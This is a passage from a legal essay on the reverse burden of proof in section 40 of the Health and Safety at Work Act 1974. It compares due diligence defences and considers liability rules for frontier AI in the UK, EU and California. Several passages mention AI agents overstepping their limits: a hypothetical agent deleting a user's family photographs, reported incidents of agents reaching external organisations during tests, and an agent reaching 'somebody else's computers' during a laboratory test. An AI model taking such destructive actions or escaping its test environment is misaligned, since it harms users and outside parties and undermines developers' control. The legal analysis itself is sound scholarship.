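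### Disclosure first, presumptions second

The European Union has chosen a milder tool for compensation claims. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers people harmed by defective products and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in stages:

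1. A claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.
2. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. The claimant must first show that what the court is asked to presume is likely.
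4. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a woman's family photographs. She does not have to explain how the model works. She can ask for the agent's logs. If the case is still too technical for her to prove, she can raise a presumption against the developer by showing that a defect in the agent probably caused the loss. The developer might then rebut the presumption with a log showing that she had told the agent to delete the folder.

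Disclosure deals with the developer's better knowledge of what it did, and the presumption for complexity deals with its greater expertise. Under section 40, the employer has to prove its case even if the prosecution already has all its records and understands them. The EU presumptions are also easier to justify because a defendant that loses pays compensation and does not get a criminal record.

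The directive places one heavier burden on defendants. A producer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. A developer therefore cannot succeed just by showing that its own staff could not find it. Member states may remove this defence.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped claimants who had to prove fault by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. They also explain that EU law classes systems as high-risk mainly by intended use, such as recruitment or policing, so the disclosure rule might not have covered a general-purpose model that a developer was still testing.

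*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that some members of the European Parliament want new liability rules after several incidents in which AI agents reached external organisations during tests. The Product Liability Directive would probably do little for the affected organisations. It compensates only individuals, and a model still in testing may never have been placed on the market.

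## Is it wrong to convict someone who may have done all they reasonably could?

It is hard to justify convicting a person who could go to prison when the jury cannot decide whether he did anything wrong. The objection is weaker when the defendant is a company that faces only a fine. Legal scholars have criticised reverse burdens for decades, but some of their best-known criticisms are weak when applied to section 40.

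The debate reaches well beyond workplace safety, and section 40 was clearly not unusual in placing a burden on the defendant. In 1996 the legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Meredith Blake found that a large minority of offences triable in the Crown Court, which hears the more serious cases, made the defendant prove something or presumed something against him. Courts and Parliament have since reduced some of these burdens to evidential ones.

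### What is a defendant presumed innocent of?

Suppose Parliament made it a crime to let anyone work on a roof, whatever precautions the employer took. A careful employer convicted under that law would have done what it prohibited. Scholars disagree about whether the conviction would breach the presumption of innocence or just be the result of a bad law.

Paul Roberts would say that a law convicting the careful roofer is bad but doesn't breach the presumption of innocence. *Reconciling Reverse Burdens of Proof with the Presumption of Innocence* (Allen, 2021) describes his view that the presumption governs only how the prosecution proves its case. The prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, but Parliament decides what the elements are. Victor Tadros and Stephen Tierney think the presumption also protects people whose conduct Parliament did not mean to punish.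 If Parliament was aiming at careless employers and drafted the offence too widely, they would count the careful roofer as innocent for the purposes of the presumption, even though the prosecution proved every element.

David Hamer objected that conduct Parliament deliberately included in an offence can hardly fall outside the offence's target. In *Innocence and Burdens of Proof in English Criminal Law*, Picinali (2014) adds an argument from the wording of Article 6(2), which protects people "charged with a criminal offence". Nobody can be innocent or guilty of a crime that does not yet exist, so the presumption of innocence cannot determine what Parliament should make criminal. Picinali thinks judges should use other rights and principles to assess that. The House of Lords took a similar view in *R v G* (2008), where Lord Hope said that Article 6(2) concerns who must prove an offence's elements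 and defences, not what they should be.

Roberts and Picinali have the better reading of Article 6(2), but it does not answer the complaint that section 40 can convict someone who did all they reasonably could. The general duties require safety only so far as is reasonably practicable, which is also the limit of what Parliament meant to punish. An employer who did everything reasonably practicable is therefore innocent under the wording of the offence as well as its purpose, and can say so without relying on Tadros and Tierney's theory.

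### Does it matter where the drafter put the words?

Roberts's theory protects defendants only in relation to the elements of an offence, so it applies here only if reasonable practicability is one of them. Picinali argues that if the prosecution must prove a fact, the law cannot logically also make the defendant disprove it. Allen gives the example of theft, which requires dishonesty. If Parliament created an "honesty defence" and made the defendant prove it, the defendant would in effect have to disprove part of the offence. Picinali thinks section 40 seems to do the same, and concludes that if it does, the employer should not carry the burden.

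The company in *AH Ltd* made much the same argument, but Parliament could easily get round it by deleting "so far as is reasonably practicable" from sections 2 and 3 and adding a defence for any employer who proves that nothing more was reasonably practicable. The mining law of 1911 worked that way. Each side would still have to prove what it has to prove now, and juries would return the same verdicts. If the present rule is unjust, the redrafted one would be too, so the injustice cannot lie in the drafting. Glanville Williams thought that the line between offences and defences often depended on "the accidents of language".

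In a reply to Williams that Glover adopts, Campbell thought the line between offence and defence could mark a real difference. On this view, an offence describes conduct that the law has some reason to prevent, and a defence describes circumstances that excuse it. For section 40, the question is whether exposing a worker to danger always needs an excuse, or is wrong only if somebody could reasonably have avoided it.

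Exposing someone to danger calls for an explanation, but it is not always wrong. After Shaun Riley died under his dumper truck, most people would have expected his employer to explain itself. A fire brigade also exposes its crews to serious danger, however well it trains and equips them, but it does nothing wrong by sending them into a burning building.

Allen avoids the drafting problem by arguing that the presumption of innocence forbids the law to make a defendant prove any fact that bears on his guilt, wherever that fact appears in the statute. Defendants would bear a legal burden only for defences that do not deny guilt, such as diplomatic immunity. Redrafting would not answer this objection, which applies to companies as well as individuals. But taken strictly, it would also seem to prevent Parliament from making a man with a knife in his pocket prove why he has it, a requirement many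 people would think reasonable.

### Would strict liability be worse?

Defenders of section 40 can reply that Parliament could have given employers no defence at all. Under this form of strict liability, an employer would be guilty of exposing someone to a risk no matter how careful it had been.

Glover's history of the offence in *Sheldrake* shows how harsh it was before Parliament added the defence in 1956. Peers debating a change in the law heard about a man who had left his car outside his house without its lights on and got rather drunk after dinner. He was in his pyjamas when the police came to ask about the car. They told him to turn on the lights, and when he did, they prosecuted him for being drunk in charge.

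That man would have been much better off with a defence he had to prove than with none. In *Sweet v Parsley*, Lord Pearce called a reverse burden "a sensible half-way house". Some American scholars similarly argue that if a legislature may abolish a defence, it may also attach conditions to it. They call this argument "the greater includes the lesser".

*R v G* strengthens this reply because it prevents courts from using Article 6(2) to object that an offence requires no fault. An employer who persuaded a court to read section 40 down might therefore provoke Parliament into abolishing the defence. Picinali doubts that the courts' position is coherent, because they will examine the substance of an offence under Article 6(2) if the defendant has to disprove fault, but not if fault is irrelevant.

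The comparison still doesn't show that section 40 is fair. A government that wanted to convict employers for unavoidable accidents would have to say so in Parliament, and might lose the vote. A conviction would also mean different things under the two laws. Hamish Stewart, whose work Allen discusses, argues that a conviction under an excessively broad offence at least accurately reflects what the defendant did. Under strict liability, a conviction would mean only that the employer had exposed somebody to danger, which the prosecution would have proved. A conviction under section 3 means that the employer could reasonably have done more, even though the jury may think that only slightly more likely than not.

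The argument that a reverse burden is milder than strict liability is a good one for companies. Parliament has long punished businesses without proof of fault, such as butchers who sold unsound meat, and a defence that the company has to prove is a real concession by comparison. The argument is much weaker for individuals. Few people would defend imprisoning someone for an accident that nobody could reasonably have prevented, so being milder than that does not make a rule fair to individual defendants.

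### Are the courts' decisions predictable?

In 2005, Ian Dennis looked for a principle behind the reverse-burden cases. According to *The Denial of Procedural Safeguards in Trials for Regulatory Offences* (Picinali, 2016), Dennis thought that if a conviction involves moral criticism of the defendant's conduct, the state should have to justify that criticism, and the defendant should carry only an evidential burden. Dennis recognised an exception for people who voluntarily accept the risks of an activity, which would explain *Johnstone* and probably section 40 too.

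Because of the exception, defendants may carry a legal burden under a regulatory statute but only an evidential one when they rely on a common law defence to a serious crime, an odd contrast that Oxford University Press' *Outline answers to essay questions* attributes to Dennis. A roofer whose worker falls to his death is therefore denied the benefit of the doubt given to a man who kills someone and pleads self-defence.

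The cases are also hard to predict. In *R v Williams* (2012), which Picinali discusses, the Court of Appeal considered the offence of possessing an imitation firearm that could readily be converted into a real one. It held that the defendant had to prove he did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that the imitation could be readily converted. The maximum sentence was ten years, the same as in the terrorism case where the House of Lords had refused to allow a legal burden.

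This is a fair criticism of the case law, but a weak objection to section 40. Since *Chargot* and *AH Ltd*, an employer's lawyer can be confident about who carries the burden. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for a legislature that wants to put a similar rule in a new statute, because it cannot be sure that the courts will apply the rule as written.

### Can courts weigh one mistake against another?

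Hamer thought courts could allocate the burden of proof by comparing the expected harm of convicting the innocent with that of acquitting the guilty. As before, let *p* be the likelihood that the employer could reasonably have done more. Let *k* be how many times worse it is to convict an employer who did enough than to acquit one who did not.

Suppose *p* is the probability that the defendant is guilty, and convicting an innocent defendant is *k* times as harmful as acquitting a guilty one. The expected harm is *k*(1 − *p*) from convicting and *p* from acquitting, so convicting is less harmful when *p* is above *k*/(*k* + 1). The old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer puts *k* at 10, so a court would need to be about 91% sure. Section 40 sets the threshold at 50%, which is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

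The table applies this to groups of 100 employers, assuming that juries' estimates are right on average and that a jury is sure only if it is at least 95% certain.

| Jury's estimate that more could have been done | Employers who had in fact done enough | Wrong verdicts under section 40 | Wrong verdicts if the prosecution carries the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45 | 45 convictions | 55 acquittals |
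| 75% | 25 | 25 convictions | 75 acquittals |
| 90% | 10 | 10 convictions | 90 acquittals |

Section 40 produces fewer mistakes in every row, but all of its mistakes are wrongful convictions. The Court of Appeal recorded the company's argument in *AH Ltd* that acquitting innocent defendants does not undermine regulation. In the second row, however, a rule that acquitted 25 innocent employers would also acquit 75 who had broken the law.

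For companies, *k* is arguably close to 1. An undeserved fine is bad, but so is acquitting a company that will keep exposing its workers to a danger it could have removed. For someone facing up to two years in prison, *k* must be much higher. Even if it were only 3, the right threshold would be 75%, but English law has no standard of proof between the civil and the criminal one.

This calculation should also include the injuries that convictions prevent, which are the best reason for thinking that a wrongful acquittal can do as much harm as a wrongful fine. But Picinali points out that the deterrent effect of easier convictions is controversial and needs testing. He also warns that the argument could justify weakening defendants' rights for almost any crime.

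Andrew Stumer objects to this kind of weighing altogether. He would apply the presumption of innocence to every fact on which the law bases punishment, and he does not think the community's interest in convictions can justify overriding it. His position is attractive when a person's liberty is at stake, but it seems less persuasive when the case is about a company's money.

### Can a careful employer complain?

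Picinali's 2016 article offers perhaps the best defence of reverse burdens for regulated businesses. His example is *Johnstone*, a case about counterfeit CDs. A trader who checked where his goods came from can easily show the court what he found. If he did not check, his lack of evidence is his own fault, and he is probably guilty anyway. So neither trader can reasonably complain about the burden, which also makes the law easier to enforce. Picinali suggests that similar reasoning may justify section 40.

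This improves on Hamer's suggestion that a defendant may have given up his ordinary procedural rights in exchange for the chance to make a profit. Picinali replies that a businessman can be expected to know that he must check his goods, but not to understand the law on burdens of proof. Even judges disagreed about section 40 until *Davies*.

Picinali's argument works well against an employer that never assessed a danger, but less well against a careful one, because a risk assessment does not prove that the employer reached the right answer.

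Suppose a factory considers a £40,000 guard for a machine, gets advice, records its reasons and decides that the guard would reduce the risk too little to justify its price. After an accident, experts disagree about whether the factory was right, and the jury cannot decide. The jury must convict, even though the factory can prove that it considered the guard carefully. The factory has reasonable grounds for complaint, and so does its owner if he employed the injured worker personally and could go to prison.

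### Would an evidential burden be enough?

In 1972 the Criminal Law Revision Committee, an official body that advised on reform, proposed making almost every burden on defendants evidential only, even when they pleaded insanity or diminished responsibility. Allen notes only two exceptions, which cover proceedings where a defendant blames a third party for breaking a regulation and cases where he says somebody else has already been convicted of the offence.

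The committee thought it repugnant to make a jury convict someone despite a reasonable doubt about his guilt. It also believed an evidential burden would solve the same problems as a legal one. According to *Codifying the Law on Evidential Burdens*, another important reason for preferring an evidential burden was to avoid confusing juries. Section 40 could confuse them, because the judge has to explain two different standards of proof.

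The proposal attracted less attention than the rest of the report. Hansard's *Criminal Law Revision Committee*, a record of a House of Lords debate, lists the four main targets of criticism as the proposals on silence, corroboration, previous convictions and hearsay. Parliament enacted section 40 in 1974 without adopting the committee's general rule. In 1980 the Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, was still waiting for a royal commission to report before considering changes to the law of criminal evidence (Hansard, 1980).

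Australia has gone further. Under its Criminal Code, a burden on the defendant is evidential unless the law provides otherwise, and official guidance is to keep legal burdens "to a minimum", according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *A common law principle*. This default might not have changed section 40, since a legislature can still opt out. But under it a legislature has to impose a legal burden deliberately, which would partly answer Ashworth's complaint about burdens that Parliament reversed without debate.

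The committee's belief that an evidential burden would work equally well is harder to assess. Lord Hope observed in *Lambert* that in practice the two burdens may differ very little. If he was right, reading section 40 down would hinder HSE little but would also help few employers. The difference matters most in complicated cases like those that worried the court in *Davies*.

Antony Duff proposed a compromise for people who take part in regulated activities. The defendant would carry an evidential burden, but the judge would tell the jury that normally only proof on the balance of probabilities could create a reasonable doubt. The word "normally" would protect a business that had kept careful records but lost them, for example in a fire.

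Allen objects that Duff's rule is really a legal burden with a lower standard of proof. He once accepted that regulated activities could justify a reverse burden, but now rejects that view. His description of the rule is probably correct, but the rule would still be more lenient than section 40 towards an employer with a good excuse for missing evidence. It would not help the factory with the £40,000 guard, because that factory's records are complete.

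### Does a company deserve the benefit of the doubt?

Stewart bases the presumption of innocence on a right to be free from reproach, which everyone has simply by being a person. That is a good reason to protect Davies, but a company is a person only in law. It cannot be imprisoned, and it cannot feel shame at a conviction as he might.

Convicting a company still harms people. A fine on an NHS trust takes money from a service that patients need, and a large fine could close a one-director firm like EGS. Section 40 can also help send a director to prison, because his guilt under section 37 depends on the company's offence. A legislature that wanted to keep the reverse burden for companies but protect individuals would therefore have to address directors' liability too. When a director is on trial, it could require the prosecution to prove the company's offence without relying on section 40.

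An Oxford University Press publication mentions the more radical option of decriminalising regulatory offences and keeping the full presumption of innocence for whatever remains a crime. A company would then pay a civil penalty, and an individual could not be imprisoned for the breach. An employer that had done everything it reasonably could might still be penalised by mistake, but it would not have a criminal conviction.

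## How do due diligence defences differ from section 40?

Many UK statutes make a business prove that it took enough care, but section 40 is stricter than most of them and applies earlier. An employer has to show that it could not reasonably have done more, while a company accused of failing to prevent bribery or fraud has to show only that its procedures were good enough. The employer can also commit its offence before anyone is harmed, but the company commits none until somebody offers or pays a bribe, or commits a fraud.

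Most of the older statutes require a defendant to prove that it "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid committing the offence. The leading case on this wording concerned a packet of washing powder. The Law Commission also found the wording in laws on short-weight goods, tobacco sales to children and pollution.

### Whose carelessness counts?

In September 1969 a Tesco store in Northwich had a poster in its window offering Radiant washing powder for 2s 11d, a shilling off. One evening an assistant found that the reduced packets had sold out, so she filled the shelf with full-price ones. She did not tell the manager, Mr Clement, who wrote "All special offers O.K." in his record book without checking the shelf. The next day a pensioner who had come for the reduced packet had to pay full price. He complained, and magistrates fined Tesco £25.

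Tesco relied on section 24 of the Trade Descriptions Act 1968, which Parliament has since largely repealed. It had to prove that the offence was due to a cause such as an accident or the default of "another person", and that it had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The magistrates accepted that Tesco had a proper system. It had sent Clement on a six-day management course and a half-day course on the Act, and an inspector visited his store every week. But the magistrates did not think a company's manager could be "another person". The Divisional Court thought he could, but upheld the conviction because Tesco had delegated supervision to Clement and he had been careless.

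In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords quashed Tesco's conviction. Lord Reid said that only the people who direct a company, normally the board, the managing director and perhaps other senior officers, act as the company itself. Clement ran one of several hundred stores and took orders from three layers of supervisors, so his carelessness did not count as the company's. Tesco had to show only that the people directing it had set up an effective system and had taken care to ensure staff followed it. Lord Diplock thought it reasonable to make a company prove this, because it knows the facts and the prosecution does not. The Court of Appeal later said much the same about employers in *Davies*.

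The prosecution's barrister asked the Lords to imagine three supermarkets with 60 staff each, one run by its owner, one by the managing director of a small company, and one by a Tesco manager. If all three make Clement's mistake, only Tesco escapes conviction. Lord Reid replied that Clement was the equivalent of the small shopkeeper, and that the authorities could prosecute him personally. The Act helped them do so by requiring a company that blamed somebody else to give the prosecutor, at least seven days before the hearing, any information that might identify that person. This ensures that somebody answers for the offence, but the large company still has an advantage over the small one. Six weeks later an MP complained that nobody had expected a large concern to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers", but the minister declined to change the law (Hansard, 1971).

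After *British Steel* and *Gateway Foodmarkets*, an employer cannot use this argument under the 1974 Act. If Clement had overlooked a dangerous floor instead of a misleading poster, Tesco would probably have been guilty.

*Nattrass* also made it hard to convict large companies of most crimes that require a guilty mind. Peters & Peters' *Hauling companies into the dock* (2022) lists certain health and safety offences among the few exceptions. Baloch, Herd and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fraud Newsletter* that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 now makes a company liable for any crime that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. This may not change the result in a case like *Nattrass*, because a store manager may be too junior to count as a senior manager. The new rule also covers whose crimes a company is liable for, whereas Tesco's appeal was about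 whose carelessness defeats a defence.

### Food sellers and their suppliers

Section 21 of the Food Safety Act 1990 uses the same formula for offences such as selling falsely described food. It also gives some sellers an easier defence. Suppose a shop sells sealed jars of honey that a supplier has diluted with syrup. The shop neither prepared nor imported the honey, so it does not have to prove that it took every reasonable precaution. It can instead prove that somebody outside its control was at fault, that it made reasonable checks or could reasonably rely on its supplier's, and that it had no reason to suspect a problem.

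Section 40 has no such shortcut, even for an employer that relied on an expert contractor.

### Adequate procedures and reasonable procedures

Two newer offences punish a company for failing to prevent somebody else's crime. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if a person associated with it bribes somebody to win business or an advantage for the company. It has a defence if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent such bribery.

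"Adequate" is an awkward word, because the procedures have failed in every case that reaches court. The Ministry of Justice's official guidance, *The Bribery Act 2010*, says that a company can have a full defence despite a particular act of bribery. The Law Commission's options paper for the government, *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022), observes that this strains the meaning of the word. Most of those the Commission consulted preferred "reasonable" procedures, the wording used in a 2017 offence of failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion.

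Parliament used that wording for the offence of failing to prevent fraud in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or one of its clients. It has a defence if it proves that it had such procedures as "it was reasonable in all the circumstances to expect", or that it was not reasonable to expect any. The government must publish guidance on suitable procedures. Section 40 has no size threshold, but under the 2023 Act an organisation counts as large only if it meets two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees.

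The fraud offence came into force on 1 September 2025. According to Trowers & Hamlins (2026), by August 2026 there had been no reported prosecutions and no deferred prosecution agreements, under which a prosecutor suspends a case while a company meets agreed conditions. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) warns against reading this as a lack of interest, because investigations into large frauds usually take years.

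The related offences have produced few contested cases either. The tax authority brought its first case against a company under the 2017 tax offence in 2025. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the defendant, Bennett Verby Ltd, appeared in court that August over an alleged fraud involving research tax credits, and that its trial is provisionally set for September 2027. In May 2026 a judge approved an agreement between the Serious Fraud Office and Ultra Electronics over alleged failures to prevent bribery in Algeria and Oman. After an eight-year investigation, the company agreed to pay a penalty of more than £10 million, plus £4.8 million in costs. Because the case settled, no jury had to decide whether the company's procedures were adequate. Companies therefore have official guidance on what counts as good enough, but little case law.

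All these statutes require the defendant to "prove" the defence. According to the Law Commission, courts normally read "prove" as imposing a legal burden, but often read "show" as imposing only an evidential one.

### When the prosecution has to prove everything

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 does not reverse the burden of proof. The prosecution must prove that the way an organisation managed its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of its duty of care, meaning that its conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. The prosecution must also prove that senior management's failings were a substantial part of the breach.

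Prosecutors can charge manslaughter and a breach of the 1974 Act together, as they did against the North East London NHS Foundation Trust, and only the lesser charge carries a reverse burden. This division is sensible because a manslaughter conviction blames an organisation for killing somebody through very bad management, so a wrongful one is a greater injustice.

| Law | What triggers liability | What the defendant must prove | Standard of care | Maximum penalty | Must harm have occurred? |
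|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 Act, sections 2, 3 and 40 | Exposing workers or the public to a risk | That it could not reasonably have done more | Every measure, unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk | Unlimited fine; 2 years in prison for individuals | No |
| Trade Descriptions Act 1968 | A false or misleading description or price | That somebody or something else caused the offence, and that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence | An effective system, properly supervised | Unlimited fine; 2 years in prison for individuals | No |
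| Food Safety Act 1990 | Supplying unsafe or misdescribed food | All reasonable precautions and all due diligence | Much the same, but easier for some sellers | Unlimited fine; 2 years in prison for individuals | No |
| Bribery Act 2010, section 7 | An associated person bribes somebody for the company's benefit | That it had adequate procedures | Adequate procedures | Unlimited fine | No, but somebody must have paid, promised or offered a bribe |
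| Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 | An associated person commits fraud to benefit the company or its client | That it had reasonable procedures, or that none were reasonable to expect | Procedures reasonable in all the circumstances | Unlimited fine | No, but somebody must have committed a fraud offence |
| Corporate Manslaughter Act 2007 | A gross breach of duty that causes a death | Nothing | Conduct not far below what could reasonably be expected | Unlimited fine | Yes, a death |

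### One more measure, or a reasonable system?

Suppose a warehouse company trains its forklift drivers well, supervises them and keeps good records, but a forklift hits a visitor on a path that a £2,000 barrier would have protected. Under section 40 the company will probably be convicted, however good its system was, because it could have put up a barrier at a proportionate cost. If it only had to prove that its procedures were reasonable, the jury would judge them as a whole, and might decide that a sensible company could have overlooked the barrier or thought it poor value. Under section 40, poor value is an excuse only if the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

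The older formula falls somewhere between these two standards. A company that left out one reasonable precaution has not taken "all" of them, and the Law Commission called the wording "a kind of counsel of perfection". But the Lords applied it in *Nattrass* by examining how Tesco chose, trained and supervised its managers. Lord Diplock also thought courts should consider cost and business practicability, because shoppers would otherwise pay higher prices to protect a few of them.

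Section 40 comes closest to a due diligence defence when a worker has made an isolated mistake. Under *Nelson*, the employer can rely on its training and supervision, as Tesco did when Clement made his.

The difference also affects how hard the burden is to discharge. A company can prove that it had a training course by producing the register. To prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable, it has to address every alternative the prosecution or the jury might think of. A procedures defence is therefore fairer to a careful company, but it may also reward one that is good at paperwork. Lord Reid recognised this danger, saying that magistrates would not be doing their duty if they accepted "a paper scheme and perfunctory efforts to enforce it".

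### Before anybody is hurt

A company with no anti-bribery procedures commits the section 7 offence only when somebody associated with it offers or pays a bribe, whereas an employer with an unguarded machine is in breach as soon as a worker is exposed to it. The consumer statutes are closer to the 1974 Act because a shop can be guilty of selling misdescribed food that harms nobody, though it must at least have offered the food for sale.

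This allows HSE to prosecute over a danger before it causes an accident. Under *Chargot*, though, HSE must in such a case prove how the employer failed in its duty, which may include much of what section 40 would otherwise have required the employer to prove.

### The Law Commission's general defence

Lord Reid complained in *Nattrass* that Parliament was adding these defences "piecemeal". In 2010 the Law Commission provisionally proposed letting courts add a due diligence defence to any statutory offence that did not require proof of fault. The defendant would have to prove the defence.

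At the time, a court faced with such an offence could either convict people who had done nothing wrong or presume that Parliament meant the prosecution to prove a guilty mind. To prove one against a large company, the prosecution usually had to show what a particular director knew, which was often close to impossible. The Commission wanted a defence of due diligence "in all the circumstances", which is more lenient than the usual formula and allows for the size of the business, so that a firm of four people would not need a multinational's compliance department.

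The Commission considered how a due diligence defence would have applied in decided cases. In *Harrow v Shah*, a newsagent's employee sold a lottery ticket to a 13-year-old boy whom he believed to be 16. The owners had told staff to ask for identification and had stuck handwritten reminders on the counter, till and lottery terminal. They had no defence in law, but the Commission thought they would have had a good chance of proving due diligence. It was less keen to help the companies in *Pioneer Concrete*, whose local managers had fixed prices against express instructions. Such managers can gain a great deal by breaking the rules, and a company may officially forbid price-fixing while tolerating it.

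Parliament has not enacted the general defence. The Law Commission put its proposals on corporate liability on hold pending a larger project, which the government requested in 2020. The resulting options paper of 2022 focused on how to attribute crimes to companies and on offences of failing to prevent crimes. In 2023 Parliament created the fraud offence with its own defence, continuing the piecemeal approach.

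### When a customer misuses the product

A seller may take care and still supply somebody who means to do harm. In *Storkwain*, which the Law Commission also discusses, a pharmacy supplied medicines on forged prescriptions that it reasonably believed were genuine. The House of Lords upheld the conviction because the offence required no fault, so taking care was no defence.

A rule like section 40 would be fairer but still severe. A pharmacy could almost always take one more precaution, such as phoning the doctor about every prescription, and it would have to prove that this was not worth the trouble. That would be especially hard to prove for misuse, because the pharmacy would have to estimate how often strangers will try to deceive it and how they would respond to another check.

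The reasonable-procedures defence suits misuse best because a seller cannot control what a customer does, but can control and record whom it supplies, what it checks and how it responds to warning signs. A legislature could borrow one condition from the Food Safety Act and deny the defence to a seller that had reason to suspect its customer.

The existing failure-to-prevent offences, however, cover only crimes by people who act for the company, such as employees and agents, and not crimes by its customers. Someone who uses an AI model to write fraudulent advertisements is not acting for the developer and does not intend to benefit it. A new offence would therefore have to cover specified kinds of customer misuse and drop the requirement that the offender intend to benefit the company. The Law Commission supports that requirement partly because a company already has good reason to prevent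 crimes against itself. That argument does not apply when the victims are strangers, whom a seller may have little commercial reason to protect.

An offence of this kind would still come too late for a product whose first serious misuse could kill many people. A legislature could make it a crime to supply such a product without reasonable procedures, whether or not anyone misuses it.

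## What would a similar rule add to the law on frontier AI?

A rule like section 40 would let a prosecutor bring a case over an AI accident without proving which safeguard the developer should have used. But Britain has no frontier AI safety statute to attach such a rule to, and the 1974 Act covers AI companies only where somebody's health or safety is at risk. Parliament would first have to create a duty, and that duty would bring most of the benefits. The burden of proof would matter only when a jury was sure that a developer had exposed others to a risk but could not decide whether the developer could reasonably have done more.

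### The law in December 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models only when developers cooperate, and it cannot order them to do anything. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. For example, developers do not have to produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, and nobody has to verify their safety claims independently. The committee also thinks there are too few controls on what companies do with models during training and testing.

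The committee's recommendations include "a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm". Its summary does not specify how strict the duty would be or who would have to prove a breach. If the duty were absolute, a developer would be liable however careful it had been. If developers had to prevent harm only so far as was reasonably practicable, someone would have to prove what was practicable, and the courts could face the *Nimmo* argument again unless Parliament settled it.

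A rule requiring safety evidence before release would burden developers differently from section 40. Under that section, a jury must convict if it cannot decide whether the defendant did all that was reasonably practicable. A regulator that could not decide whether a model was safe might instead delay its release. Delay would cost the developer money, but it would protect the public earlier than a prosecution would, and without a criminal conviction.

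In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, which are often less able to prevent harm. Its announcement of the report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calls for a single regulator, prior approval for some high-risk systems, and a requirement of due diligence at every stage from design to use. This would make due diligence a duty, whereas in the older British statutes it is a defence that the defendant has to prove. The announcement does not specify who would bear the burden of proof if a developer were accused of breaching that duty.

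Ministers have not committed to either committee's plan. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for international discussion, including rapid reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts. Byrne (2026) published the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

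Six days later the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). His main worry was that Britain might lose access to frontier models, which companies develop first in the United States and then in China. He said this "would be counterproductive" (Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026).

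Some evidence supports that worry. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The higher EU figure is consistent with regulation causing some delays. But the UK has no frontier AI statute, so the British delays must have other causes.

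Reynolds's objection also depends on what a new law would cover. If it applied to everyone who supplied a model to British customers, a foreign company might stay out of the British market. A law on how developers run tests in Britain would not apply to models tested in California, though companies might then move their riskier tests abroad.

The government is seeking some powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith, who opposes the move, describes a new clause that would let ministers inspect AI companies, test their systems and impose sanctions on those that refused to comply. The Bill could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company used its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the government's AI amendment to 19 October and says secondary legislation and consultation will follow. The Commons considered the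 Lords' changes on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Inspection would help a regulator find out what a developer had done, but it would not by itself create a general duty to be safe.

### Who has to prove what elsewhere?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, and must prove it. Because each developer writes its own framework, a violation is easier to prove when a company has broken a clear promise than when it promised very little.

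SB 53 reverses the burden of proof in whistleblower cases. If an employee proves that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, the developer must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. That is a higher standard than an employer must meet under section 40, but the developer risks a civil judgment rather than a criminal conviction.

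The EU AI Act also puts some smaller burdens on developers. Kierans and colleagues note that its duties on frontier developers depend on the computing power and capabilities of their models and on how people use them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has capabilities that could pose a systemic risk. A developer that claims its model is an exception must substantiate the claim. A developer that does not follow an approved code of practice or a European standard must demonstrate that it complies in some other way, much as an employer must under section 17 of the 1974 Act.

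The European Commission can fine a developer, however, only if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A developer could therefore argue that the Act did not cover an accident during a laboratory test, although that argument would be harder to make once the agent had reached somebody else's computers.

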